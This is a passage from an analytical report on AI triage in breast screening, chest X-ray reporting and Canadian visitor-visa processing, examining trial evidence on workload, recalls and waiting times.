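How much the saved readings could shorten the queue depends on how much of their time radiologists spend reading mammograms. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, combined staffing figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres with reading times recorded in 2024. Half of all readings took 25 seconds or less, but they counted each as one minute to avoid underestimating the work. Even at that rate, reading about 247,000 mammograms twice needed only 6.5 of the 70.7 full-time radiologist posts, or 9%. If AI replaced one reader for every woman, it would free about 3.3 posts, or 4.5% of radiologists' total work.

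More recalls could use up the time AI saves. A recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, as much as 60 readings. Hovda and colleagues calculated that if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra follow-up would need 4.6 posts, more than AI would save. On the same assumptions, a recall rate of about 4.9% would cancel the saving. In MASAI, the recall rate rose by only 0.15 percentage points, which would use up about a tenth of the time saved.

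A saving of 4.5% could matter in an overloaded centre. In the simple model of a queue with one officer, an officer who is 90% busy and loses 4.5% of the work finishes each case almost 30% sooner on average. A centre with plenty of spare capacity would gain almost nothing. The model also assumes that the freed hours go to the same queue, and a hospital short of radiologists may well use them elsewhere.

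### The hidden cost of disputed cases

British screening uses arbitration where Swedish screening uses a consensus meeting. Some centres use it when the two readers disagree, and others whenever either reader wants a recall. If AI replaces the second reader and disagrees with the first more often than a human would, the extra arbitration offsets some of the work saved.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres to compare a human second reader with Google's software. They paired the original first reader's decision with either the original second reader's or the software's, then had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate every case that needed it. Using the software halved the number of first and second readings done by people but increased arbitrations.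 These rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125, at the centre that already arbitrated every proposed recall.

Warren and colleagues estimate net savings in reading time of 36% and 44%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Those percentages are relative to the time for first and second readings alone. If the baseline includes the time the centres were already spending on arbitration, the savings are about 33% and 34%. They fall to roughly 30% after allowing for the 8.7% of women whose scans the software could not process, for instance because of breast implants, and who would still need two human readers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a larger study of the same software, estimated a similar saving of 32% by simulation.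 Its researchers also ran the software in the background at 12 British sites and found that they had to recalibrate its thresholds for current scans. The thresholds affect workload by changing the number of disputes.

The factor of five is a rough assumption. In Norway, a consensus discussion lasted a little over two minutes on average and occupied two or three radiologists, so it took at least six times as much radiologist time as an average reading. Experience in Aberdeen suggests a lower factor. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the live screening of 10,889 women there, with AI as an extra reader. The AI flagged 1,345 scans that two people had cleared, and about 90% of the additional reviews took a minute or less. Together, these reviews led to 55 recalls and 11 more cancers found.

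The reduction in human readings also depends on how many people do each of these extra reviews. De Vries and colleagues simulated keeping the reviews but letting AI replace the second reader whenever it and the first reader agreed that a scan was clear. Human readings would fall by 31% with one person per review, but by only 19% with three.

Arbitration affected accuracy as well as time in the London study. Before arbitration, the first reader and AI flagged 32% of the cancers that later surfaced between screenings, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%. Arbitration removed most of AI's advantage, but also many of its false alarms. AI with one reader was non-inferior to two readers on sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of five percentage points.

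MASAI largely avoided the problem, since consensus meetings were rare and only slightly more common with AI than without it. This is probably because radiologists could dismiss an AI mark or score they disagreed with, whereas in the British design the same disagreement sent the scan to arbitration. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) also found that using AI to sort scans consistently reduced radiologists' work, but that using it to replace a second reader "may simply shift effort to arbitration".

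### Letting AI clear scans alone

A more radical design is delegation, in which AI clears low-risk scans and no radiologist reads them. MASAI's results show why this is tempting. Among the first 40,000 women in its AI group, 76% had risk scores of 1 to 7. Radiologists found only six of the group's 244 cancers in these women, or one for about every 5,000 scans. If no radiologist had read these low-risk scans, the number of readings would have been about 80% lower than with double reading, instead of 44% lower.

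Screening would then have missed up to six more cancers, or 0.15 per 1,000 women, assuming radiologists did equally well on the other scans. It might also have missed women with symptoms. In the group whose scans had a single reader, a quarter of recalls were for something the woman had reported, such as a lump. Software that analyzes only the image cannot take those reports into account, so a clinic would need another way to pick them up.

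Most of the evidence on AI-only clearance comes from simulations that apply a rule to past scans. All the AI-only clearance designs reviewed by Sossavi and colleagues were retrospective. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if no one had read the scans tagged normal. Radiologists in the AI group had found 20 of the group's 1,679 cancers in those scans. Without those 20, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, compared with 17.6% higher in the study itself. Recalls would have been 15% lower than with double reading, because no one could have raised a false alarm about a scan that AI had cleared.

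Such simulations assume that radiologists would read the remaining scans as before. In PRAIM, cancer would have been more than twice as common among those scans as among the full set. This might make radiologists more alert, or it might lead them to recall too many women.

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, published in March 2026, came closer to live use. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the trial, in 31,301 women, compared standard double reading with a strategy in which AI classified low-risk scans as normal and two radiologists read the rest with its support. The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. If a recall takes an hour and a reading takes a minute, as in the Norwegian calculation, the extra recalls would use up about a third of the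 time saved.

However, each scan in Córdoba also went through standard double reading, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026). It appears that no woman relied on AI alone. Double reading every scan was a careful way to find out what AI would miss, but it could not test how a screening programme works when radiologists don't read the cleared scans. ScreenPoint Medical, whose software the trial used, adds that neither the software's US clearance nor its European certificate covers this use.

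AI-only clearance could shorten waits more directly than MASAI's design, because nearly two-thirds of women would not have to wait for a radiologist and could, in principle, have a result within minutes. The published reports of the Córdoba trial cover workload, detection and recalls, but not waiting times.

Errors would also become harder to notice. If AI wrongly cleared a scan, the cancer might not be found until the woman developed symptoms or came to her next screening. Auditing a sample would help less than it does elsewhere, because cancers are so rare among low-risk scans. If the Swedish radiologists had audited 5% of the 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7, they would have read about 1,500 and most likely found no cancer. The Córdoba researchers, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, call for automated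 checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI before any clinic adopts the method.

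## Same-day mammogram follow-up in San Francisco and Chicago

Two American studies measured how long women waited, whereas MASAI counted readings. Both American studies used AI to reorder the readings. A model selected a minority of mammograms for a radiologist to read while the women were still at the clinic, so those who needed further imaging could often have it during the same visit. Radiologists read the other mammograms as usual.

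### Where the weeks go

Women in the United States usually go home after a mammogram. Radiologists read the scans in batches, anywhere from the same day to more than a week later, according to *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Same-Day Breast Cancer Diagnostic Testing*, a project page of the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. They recall about one woman in ten for a second visit, which involves a more detailed mammogram, an ultrasound or both. If those images still look suspicious, she usually makes a third visit for a biopsy. About 95% of recalled women do not have cancer.

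*Rate and Timeliness of Diagnostic Evaluation and Biopsy After Recall* (Oluyemi, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a national database of 2.9 million abnormal screening mammograms. The median wait was nine days for further imaging, then another 21 days for a biopsy. These figures exclude the one-third of women with no recorded follow-up.

*Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports much longer waits at a public hospital in San Francisco, where 92% of patients have public insurance or none. Under the hospital's usual routine, screening results for women with high AI risk scores were ready after a median of about three hours, but those whom radiologists recalled finished further imaging a median of 35.5 days after the mammogram. Going by these medians, the time to a screening result was only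 about 0.4% of that wait. The rest was spent reaching the woman, finding an appointment and getting her back to the clinic.

An older study of eight facilities in and around San Francisco suggests that a shortage of staff and appointments causes much of this delay. In *Mammography facilities serving vulnerable women have longer follow-up times*, Karliner, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) found that the four slower facilities averaged 3.3 full-time radiologists for diagnostic scans, compared with 5.5 at the four faster ones. The average wait for the next available biopsy appointment was 7.5 days at the slower facilities and 1.8 days at the faster ones. Among women with cancer, those who started at a slower facility had 45% higher odds of an advanced-stage diagnosis, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

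### The San Francisco study

Chung and colleagues used Mirai, an open-source model that uses a mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year. They ran it on 114,229 of the hospital's past mammograms and set the threshold to flag the 10% with the highest risk scores, a group small enough for the clinic to handle. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the hospital screened 4,145 women, and the model flagged 525 of them (12.7%).

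On one or two days a week, a research coordinator offered flagged women an immediate reading. Of the 115 women flagged on those days, 100 took part. The comparison group was the 410 women the model flagged on other days, when it ran in the background and neither the women nor the radiologists knew the result.

| Time from the mammogram | With the same-day service | Flagged women without it |
|---|---|---|
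| To screening result (median) | 13 minutes (94 women) | 3.2 hours (410 women) |
| To end of further imaging (median) | 1.3 hours (30 women) | 35.5 days (79 women) |
| To biopsy (median) | 20 days (13 women) | 59 days (37 women) |
| To biopsy, women with cancer only (mean) | 9.5 days (6 women) | 73.8 days (10 women) |

The fall in the wait for further imaging, from five weeks to a little over an hour, is far too large to be due to chance. The size of the gain for women with cancer is much less certain because it comes from comparing six women with ten. The data are so limited that the 95% confidence interval for the six runs from −1.6 to 20.6 days, which includes impossible negative waits. Still, the middle half of the six waited between one and 17 days, and the middle half of the ten between 53 and 100. The service days depended on the coordinator's availability rather than random selection,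 but the women screened on those days were similar to the others in age and breast density.

Most of the time saved came before women finished further imaging. Subtracting the mean time to imaging from the mean time to biopsy suggests that women then waited about 18 days for a biopsy with the service and 25 without it. This comparison is rough because not everyone who had imaging needed a biopsy. Only two women had a biopsy on the day of their mammogram. The others skipped the queue for imaging but then joined the ordinary queue for biopsies.

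Faster reading may also have changed the decisions. Radiologists recalled 31% of the women in the service and 21.5% of the flagged women in the comparison group. The radiologists knew the AI had flagged the women in the service, but did not see the scores. Chung and colleagues suggest that this made them more willing to recall women, and that asking for more images was easier while the woman was still in the building. Radiologists found 60 cancers per 1,000 women with the service and 24 without it, but there were so few cancers that the difference could easily be due to chance, and the study can't show whether the extra recalls were useful.

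### The Chicago trial

Google and Northwestern University ran a trial with a stronger design, because it assigned women at random. Friedewald, Jansen and colleagues (2025, *Triaging mammography with artificial intelligence*) enrolled 1,000 women between March 2021 and May 2022 and analysed 855, with 463 in the AI group and 392 in usual care. Most exclusions happened because mammography machines were not connected to the software or did not work properly. When the AI flagged a scan, the software emailed a coordinator, who alerted a radiologist on duty for immediate readings. If no radiologist was free within 30 minutes, the scan joined the ordinary list.

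Women in usual care who needed further imaging waited an average of 25.6 days for it, and those who needed a biopsy waited an average of 55.9 days for a diagnosis. In the AI group, the wait for imaging was 6.4 days (25%) shorter and the wait for a biopsy diagnosis was 16.8 days (30%) shorter. With 95% confidence, the reductions were at least 0.3 days for imaging and 5.1 days for biopsy diagnosis. The trial is therefore good evidence that waits fell, but the average wait for imaging may have fallen by less than a day.

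These reductions look small compared with San Francisco's because the Chicago averages include women whom the AI did not flag. Radiologists recalled 79 women in the AI group. The AI had flagged 33 of them, and 24 had further imaging on the same visit. If those 24 waited zero days, the other 55 must have waited about 28 days on average, which is close to the 25.6 days in usual care. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the 24 women who had same-visit imaging.

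As in San Francisco, radiologists in Chicago recalled a larger share of flagged women with immediate reading. They recalled 25% of the women flagged in the AI group and 18% of those whom the software would have flagged in usual care, though this difference could be due to chance.

### The AI's choice and the same-day service

*How New AI Cuts Breast Cancer Screening Time for High-Risk Women* (Marks, 2026), an announcement from the University of California, San Francisco, credits the model with cutting the wait for further imaging from several weeks to about an hour. But the model had flagged the women in both groups being compared. The groups differed in whether a radiologist read the scan at once and the clinic found room for further imaging. The study therefore measured the effect of same-day service on women the AI had already flagged, not how much the AI's selection added.

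Clinics can provide same-day service without AI. *Disparities in Same-Day Diagnostic Imaging in Breast Cancer Screening* (Dontchos and colleagues, 2022) describes a programme, begun during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which one radiologist read only screening mammograms, as they came in, while others handled the further imaging. The share of women with abnormal scans who had further imaging the same day rose from 14.8% to 60.7%. In Chicago's AI group, the share was about 30%. The two figures come from different clinics, and the pandemic may have affected the first, but they suggest that reading every scan immediately gets same-day imaging to more recalled women than immediately reading only the scans that AI picks. Reading every scan immediately also requires a dedicated radiologist all day.

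AI is useful when a clinic can read only some scans immediately. To estimate how useful, Friedewald and colleagues simulated selecting 29% of women at random for immediate reading, about the same share as the AI had flagged. On average, random selection would include 29% of the women who needed further imaging, while the AI flagged 42% of them. Random selection with the same staff and machines might therefore have produced roughly two-thirds of the gain in waits for further imaging. The AI's advantage was larger for biopsies, since it flagged 67% of the women who needed one. It also flagged all three women in the AI group who had cancer, though that is too few to support a firm conclusion.

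Later research suggests that AI could find many of the cancers while flagging far fewer scans. *Artificial Intelligence Could Help Prioritize Mammograms for Faster Follow-Up* (Miglioretti, 2026) reports on two commercial tools that scored 3,468 past mammograms from the University of California, Davis. For both tools, the highest-scoring 2% of scans included half of the 20 cancers radiologists had found at screening. That 2% is about 69 scans in eleven weeks, or little more than one per working day. With only 20 cancers, the true share found in the top 2% could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. The study was retrospective, so it did not change any patient's wait.

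### Women outside the flagged group

All of these models were much better at picking out women with cancer than at picking out women who would be recalled.

| Scans | Share flagged | Share of recalled women flagged | Cancers found at screening that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 12.7% | At least 22% | 17 of 25 |
| Chicago, both groups | 29% | 39% | 6 of 6 |
| Davis, top 2% | 2% | 7.5–9% | 10 of 20 |
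| Davis, top 10% | 10% | 26–29% | 15 to 18 of 20 |

One way to measure this is the chance that a randomly chosen scan of the kind sought scores higher than a randomly chosen other scan. Random scoring would give 0.5. For the Davis tools, AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans* gives 0.95 and 0.91 for cancers found at screening, but only 0.68 and 0.67 for recalls. Miglioretti points out that developers train such tools to detect cancer, whereas radiologists also recall women for harmless features that look suspicious.

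Most recalled women therefore still have to come back another day. Nearly all of them are healthy, so the delay is unlikely to harm them physically, but they face weeks of worry. A clinic that mainly wants to spare women this worry would gain less from AI than one that mainly wants to diagnose cancer sooner.

The more serious problem is that Mirai does not flag some women who have cancer. In San Francisco, eight of the 25 cancers were in women it had not flagged, who would have waited as before even if the service had run every day. On the days the service ran, radiologists found nine cancers. Six of those women got the faster service, one was flagged but did not take part, and two were not flagged. These counts leave out cancers that the radiologists missed. In Chicago, all six cancers found from mammograms were in flagged women, but the confidence interval for that share extends down to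 54%.

Women whom Mirai did not flag waited about as long on service days as on other days. Their median wait for further imaging was 37 days on service days and 40 days on other days. For biopsy, the medians were 46 and 49 days, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is reassuring, but the service ran only one or two days a week, and any effect on later appointments would have spread across both kinds of day.

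### When there is room for same-day imaging

The San Francisco service was small enough to fit into gaps in the clinic's day. The clinic screened about 31 women per working day. At the study's rates, about four would be flagged, and one or two of those would need further imaging. The clinic was already fitting in up to two unscheduled diagnostic examinations a day. Radiologists said the service needed no extra staff, but the research coordinator did much of the work of finding women and giving them their results. Even with these small numbers, four women missed their immediate reading because the radiologists were too busy, and five of the 31 women recalled during the study could not have their imaging the same day.

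A threshold set on past scans can flag more women than intended. Friedewald and colleagues chose theirs to flag 14% of women, but it flagged 29%. At that rate, a clinic the size of San Francisco's would have had nine immediate readings a day instead of four.

Lin, Hoyt and colleagues (2024), in *Using Discrete Event Simulation to Design and Assess an AI-aided Workflow*, simulated a workflow at a busier breast imaging centre in Los Angeles. AI assessed every screening mammogram on the spot, and women with confirmed suspicious scans went straight to further imaging. In the simulation, with no added resources, the centre completed 4% fewer appointments a day, the average visit lengthened from 61 to 76 minutes, and waits within the clinic rose by 13–31%.

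Adding an ultrasound machine and a technologist roughly restored the number of appointments to its old level, because nine in ten women who had further imaging needed an ultrasound. Staying open half an hour longer also worked, but adding a mammography machine and a technologist was not enough. The simulation probably overstates the lasting strain, because it kept the usual number of diagnostic appointments even though women seen the same day would not need one later. However, it also assumed that radiologists were never the bottleneck, which could understate the strain.

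About a third of the 136 American facilities in the Radiological Society of North America's report *Racial Disparities Seen in Same-Day Breast Diagnostic and Biopsy Services* did not offer same-day diagnostic services. These facilities could still use AI to decide which scans to read first, but at San Francisco's usual pace, this would shorten a recalled woman's five-week wait by only hours. In LungIMPACT, an English trial of using AI to choose which chest X-rays to read first, faster reports did not lead to faster diagnosis.

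## Chest X-rays in England: faster reports but no faster diagnosis

LungIMPACT was a randomised trial of using AI to reorder chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts, which run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues found that X-ray reports came sooner but lung cancer diagnoses did not (*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, 2026).

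### From the family doctor to a diagnosis

A patient with a lasting cough, for example, sees a family doctor, who requests a chest X-ray. A radiographer takes the X-ray and the patient usually goes home. Later, a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer writes the report. If the X-ray looks suspicious, the patient needs a CT scan, which shows the lungs in much more detail. If cancer still seems likely, the patient goes to a specialist clinic for further tests, and a team of specialists meets to discuss the results.

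NHS England's *Best practice timed diagnostic pathways* sets targets for some of these stages. NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026) gives the median times in March 2026 for patients whose family doctor requested the scan.

| Stage | Target | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Request to X-ray | None | 3 days |
| X-ray to report | At once or within 24 hours | 2 days |
| Wait for a CT scan | Same day or within 72 hours | 18 days |
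| CT scan to report | None | 5 days |

The later targets are a clinic visit by day 6 after referral, the team meeting by day 21 and an answer by day 28.

The 18-day wait is for all chest and abdominal CT scans that family doctors request directly, including routine ones. Patients with a suspicious X-ray usually get a CT scan sooner. In LungIMPACT, among cancer patients whose X-rays were classed as abnormal by both the AI and the radiologist, the median time was eight days to the CT scan and 38 days to the diagnosis. Going by these medians, about 30 of the 38 days came after the scan.

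### How the trial worked

The trial ran from July 2023 to December 2024 and covered 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had requested for 86,945 people. Qure.ai's qXR software checked each X-ray for 29 kinds of abnormality. On half of the weekdays, chosen at random for each trust, it sent an alert to the reporting list whenever an X-ray looked abnormal. On the other days it sent no alerts, but whoever reported the X-ray could still see the AI's marks. The trial therefore tested the effect of the alerts, not whether AI helps people read X-rays.

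According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), staff might ask patients on alert days to wait while they checked the X-ray, and might offer a CT scan that day "if possible". The trial did not require hospitals to do either, and it did not give them extra scanning slots.

### What changed and what did not

The table gives median times from the X-ray. The ratio is the average time with alerts divided by the average time without them. Both averages are geometric means, which a few very long waits do not distort much. A ratio below 1 means patients waited less on alert days.

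| Time from X-ray to | With alerts | Without alerts | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| Any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days | 1.00 (0.91–1.10) |
| CT scan recommended in the X-ray report | 6 days | 7 days | 1.02 (0.81–1.28) |
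| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

Only the time to the report clearly changed. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis was also similar in the two groups.

The median time to a CT scan was longer than the time to a diagnosis, even though the scan normally comes first, because the two figures cover different groups of patients. The diagnosis figure covers the 558 people found to have lung cancer. The CT figure covers 13,347 people who had any CT scan after their X-ray, often months later and for an unrelated reason. When Woznitza and colleagues checked the records, they found that the X-ray had never prompted a scan that took place more than 14 days later. Only 2,766 of the scans, about a fifth, took place within 14 days, so the 53-day median for CT is a poor measure of how fast hospitals followed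 up suspicious X-rays.

The two-day difference in time to diagnosis could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 17% faster to 16% slower. The trial's designers planned for a fall from 63 days to 53, or 16% (Clarke and Ndwandwe, 2025, *Health Economic Analysis Plan*). The interval just includes a 16% improvement, so the paper's claim that it "conclusively" shows no effect on time to diagnosis is a little too strong. However, the counts of fast CT scans suggest that little changed. Patients had 88 same-day scans on alert days and 84 on other days, and 241 and 236 scans respectively within 72 hours.

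However, slightly more patients had a CT scan within 14 days when alerts were on (about 3.4%) than when they were off (3.0%). Comparing waiting times only among people who had a scan would miss such an increase. But the share of patients scanned within 14 days was not one of the trial's planned outcomes, and the increase did not lead to measurably faster diagnosis.

### The limit set by other stages

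Suppose one stage takes up a share *s* of the total time, and a new tool cuts the length of that stage by a fraction *f*. If the other stages take as long as before, then

reduction in total time = *s* × *f*

This can never be more than *s*, however good the tool is. Computer scientists know the same limit as Amdahl's law.

In LungIMPACT, a report took 47 hours without alerts and a diagnosis took 46 days, so reporting was about 4% of the total. Alerts cut the reporting time by 27%, or about 13 hours, which is about 1% of the time to diagnosis. Even instant reports would have saved only about two days. These figures are approximate, because the 47 hours is a median for all patients and reports for people with cancer may have been faster.

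Faster reporting alone therefore could not have produced the ten-day improvement the designers planned for. They were relying on faster reports to speed up the later stages too. In a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, Woznitza explained why this didn't happen: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". Those next steps included telling the patient, doing the CT scan, seeing the patient in clinic and holding the team meeting.

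Getting X-ray reports 13 hours sooner may not have led to earlier CT scans. If a hospital's CT scanners are always busy, they scan the same number of people each day however quickly X-ray reports arrive, so patients would join the CT queue 13 hours earlier and wait in it 13 hours longer.

The reports were also rarely immediate. On alert days, three-quarters of X-rays took more than 6.6 hours to report, by which time most patients would have gone home. That includes X-rays the AI had not flagged, but the AI marked an opacity (a pale patch on the lung) on at least 19,000 of the 93,326 X-rays. If all of those were given priority, about one patient in five was at the front of the queue.

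The 13-hour gain may be somewhat exaggerated. Reordering adds no reporting staff, so other X-rays may have waited longer, including those left over from days without alerts. A hospital that used alerts every day would have no such leftover X-rays for the prioritised ones to overtake.

### Immediate reports with a same-day CT scan

An earlier trial, radioX, had given the designers reason to hope that faster reports would lead to faster diagnosis. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) covers 8,682 X-rays at one London hospital in 2017 and 2018. The trial did not use AI. In half-day sessions chosen at random, radiographers reported each X-ray before the patient left, and in the other sessions they reported it within 24 hours. The median time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days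 without it.

Faster reading cannot explain a gain of 31 days, because reports in the comparison group already took a median of one hour. In the immediate sessions, patients with a suspicious X-ray were also offered a CT scan the same day, which the radiographer could request directly. An hour's delay matters a great deal if the patient goes home during that hour and then has to wait for an appointment. The formula above holds only if the other stages stay the same, but in radioX, as in the San Francisco mammogram study, the next stage also became faster.

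Working faster did not seem to make the radiographers less accurate. Radiologists reported 95% of the X-rays again without seeing the first report. Where the two reports differed, independent specialists judged 62% of the radiographers' reports and 61% of the radiologists' reports to be accurate.

The size of the gain in radioX is uncertain. Only 49 patients had lung cancer, 27 of them in the immediate group, and small trials with striking results often overstate the effect. The slowest quarter of patients waited at least 70 days with immediate reporting and at least 78 days without it, a much smaller difference than the one between the medians. A nearby hospital without immediate reporting also had a median of 63 days, which suggests the comparison group was not unusually slow, but that figure comes from 11 cancers.

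LungIMPACT and radioX therefore don't contradict each other. LungIMPACT made reports 13 hours faster but left hospitals to find room for a scan, while radioX made reports about an hour faster and offered the scan at once.

### Where the AI and the radiologists disagreed

In LungIMPACT, the AI and the final report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). Many of the disagreements were unrelated to cancer. Expert reviewers examined 26,505 of these X-rays and found nothing to act on in 21,511. Woznitza and colleagues report that 6,750 (23.9%) needed action, but this number seems to include the 1,756 that nobody reviewed. The categories they list add up to 4,994, or 18.8% of those reviewed. Most of the 4,994 were matters for the family doctor, and 672 were suspected lung cancers.

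The AI gave many false alarms. Among the X-rays with a disagreement, reviewers confirmed 1,306 of the lung nodules it had marked and rejected 5,783. Reporters said they could dismiss most false alarms quickly. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff at the five trusts for *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*. Some staff worried that false alarms would lead to more CT referrals. The researchers also found that the usefulness of triage depended on how busy a department was.

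For people with lung cancer, the time to diagnosis depended heavily on what the AI and the radiologist had made of the X-ray.

| Judged abnormal by | People with lung cancer | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 450 | 38 days |
| Radiologist only | 22 | 50 days |
| AI only | 53 | 106 days |
| Neither | 33 | 177 days |

The 53 people whose X-rays only the AI judged abnormal waited 68 days longer for a diagnosis than those in the first row. If they had been diagnosed as quickly, the average wait for all 558 people would have fallen by roughly six days, about three times what instant reporting could save. This is an upper estimate, because the AI may have flagged something other than the cancer, and the radiologists could already see the AI's marks when they reported the X-rays as normal. Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few cases where the reporter had definitely made a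 mistake. Following up everything the AI flagged would also send many healthy people for CT scans.

### Whether hospitals should use the alerts

Woznitza and colleagues recommend that hospitals using AI for chest X-rays in this setting not use it to reorder the reporting list. The alerts add cost and complexity and did not help patients get a diagnosis sooner.

In *AI found to not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, the charity Patient Safety Learning replied that the trial had left the care pathway unchanged, and concluded that hospitals must improve the pathway if AI is to flag cases for a second look. The investigators largely agree. They deliberately left the pathway unchanged, because changing it while introducing AI would have made it impossible to tell which change had helped. They now suggest that an AI alert should prompt an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, a set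 of follow-up tests.

That combination is promising but has little evidence. Woznitza and colleagues cite one English hospital trust where the time from X-ray to CT scan fell from 6 to 3.6 days after it introduced AI, and a Scottish service where the time to treatment fell from 58 to 51 days. Both had reorganised their services at the same time, and neither study was randomised, so the AI may have contributed little. Scotland is now considering a national scheme in which patients whose X-rays the AI rates as high risk would get a fast report and then a CT scan within 72 hours, according to Right Decisions' *Lung cancer*, a page of Scottish clinical guidance.

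*AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026), published less than three months after the trial, announced £20 million to bring AI tools for chest X-rays to every trust in England by 2029. It presents the tools mainly as a second pair of eyes for radiologists, a use that LungIMPACT did not test. But its evidence for faster diagnosis is that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". The two figures may not cover the same kinds of scan. Even if the tools did save four days and patients were diagnosed four days sooner as a result, that would be about 9% of the 46 days to diagnosis in the trial.

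More than 99% of the X-rays in LungIMPACT did not lead to a diagnosis of lung cancer. For people whose X-ray is clear, the process may end with the report, and getting it sooner spares them some worry. Alerts that move abnormal X-rays to the front of the queue are likely to help these people least.

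## Visitor visas in Canada: software may approve eligibility but not refuse

In LungIMPACT, software changed the order of the work and people still made every decision. Since 2018, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has let software make one of the two main judgments on routine visitor visa applications, but only in the applicant's favour. IRCC says this makes the judgment 87% faster. That figure measures officers' work rather than applicants' waits, and the best evidence on waits comes from a similar system for spouses.

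### Two questions and one final decision

A visitor must be both eligible and admissible. Visitors are eligible if they meet the requirements for a visit, including that an officer believes they will leave on time. They are admissible if there is no reason to keep them out, such as a criminal record, a security threat or a false statement.

Nalbandian (2021) describes the system in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, based partly on interviews with immigration officials. Rules written by experienced officers first pick out complex files, such as those with signs of criminality. A second set of rules, which machine learning derived from past applications, sorts the remaining files into three tiers. The software approves eligibility for Tier 1, the simplest, and makes no decisions about the rest. An officer checks every applicant's admissibility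 and makes every final decision.

The first pilot covered online applications from China. *Augmented Decision-making @ IRCC* (Laferrière and McPherson, 2019) gives the share of applications in each group. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| Group | Share of applications | Who decides eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Complex under the officers' rules | 38% | Officer |
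| Tier 1 (low complexity) | 40% | Software |
| Tier 2 (medium complexity) | 11% | Officer |
| Tier 3 (high complexity) | 12% | Officer |

This is delegation of one stage. The automated share was 40% for eligibility and zero for the decision as a whole.

Machine learning produced the second set of rules but does not judge applications. IRCC's team compared hundreds of models and chose one whose workings people can follow, because a "black box" model performed only slightly better. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the system cannot create or adopt new rules on its own. During the pilot, however, Laferrière and McPherson described a machine that adjusted automatically to data on visitors who had broken the conditions of their stay.

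### A routine file and a complex one

Suppose a woman in Shanghai visited Canada four years ago, went home on time, and now applies to go again. Her file triggers none of the officers' rules, and the second set of rules puts it in Tier 1. The software approves her eligibility, with a director general at IRCC as the official decision-maker. An officer then screens her for security and criminality. Officers have instructions not to reconsider eligibility in Tier 1 unless they come across something that affects it, for instance while checking the passport. If nothing comes up, she gets her visa.

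If a ten-year-old boy applies to travel alone, the officers' rules flag his file because he needs a letter of consent. An officer then reads the whole application, asks for the letter if it is missing, and decides both eligibility and admissibility. A first-time traveller with no obvious problem might also get a full review, because the second set of rules could put the file in Tier 2 or 3.

Officers often approve applications after a full review. IRCC uses a similar tool for visitor records, which let people already in Canada stay longer, and says that officers will still approve most of the applications that the tool does not approve.

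### What became 87% faster

According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, the system can assess routine files for eligibility 87% faster. The number probably comes from the China pilot, which IRCC evaluated in late 2018. Laferrière and McPherson reported that a low-risk file took 6 minutes 48 seconds before the pilot and a Tier 1 file took 52 seconds during it, a reduction of 87%.

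The figure counts minutes of work, so it measures a cut in review time, not in the total time taken to reach a decision. Laferrière and McPherson presented it as a saving in staff costs that could lead to faster service.

The baseline is also uncertain, because Tier 1 files may be simpler than the low-risk files that officers handled before, and so would have been fairly quick anyway. It is unclear what the 52 seconds include. The software approves eligibility without an officer, so the officer presumably spends that time on the remaining checks. The saving would then apply to all of the officer's work on the file, but IRCC (2019), in a presentation to the Law Commission of Ontario a month later, said the 87% applied only to positive eligibility decisions.

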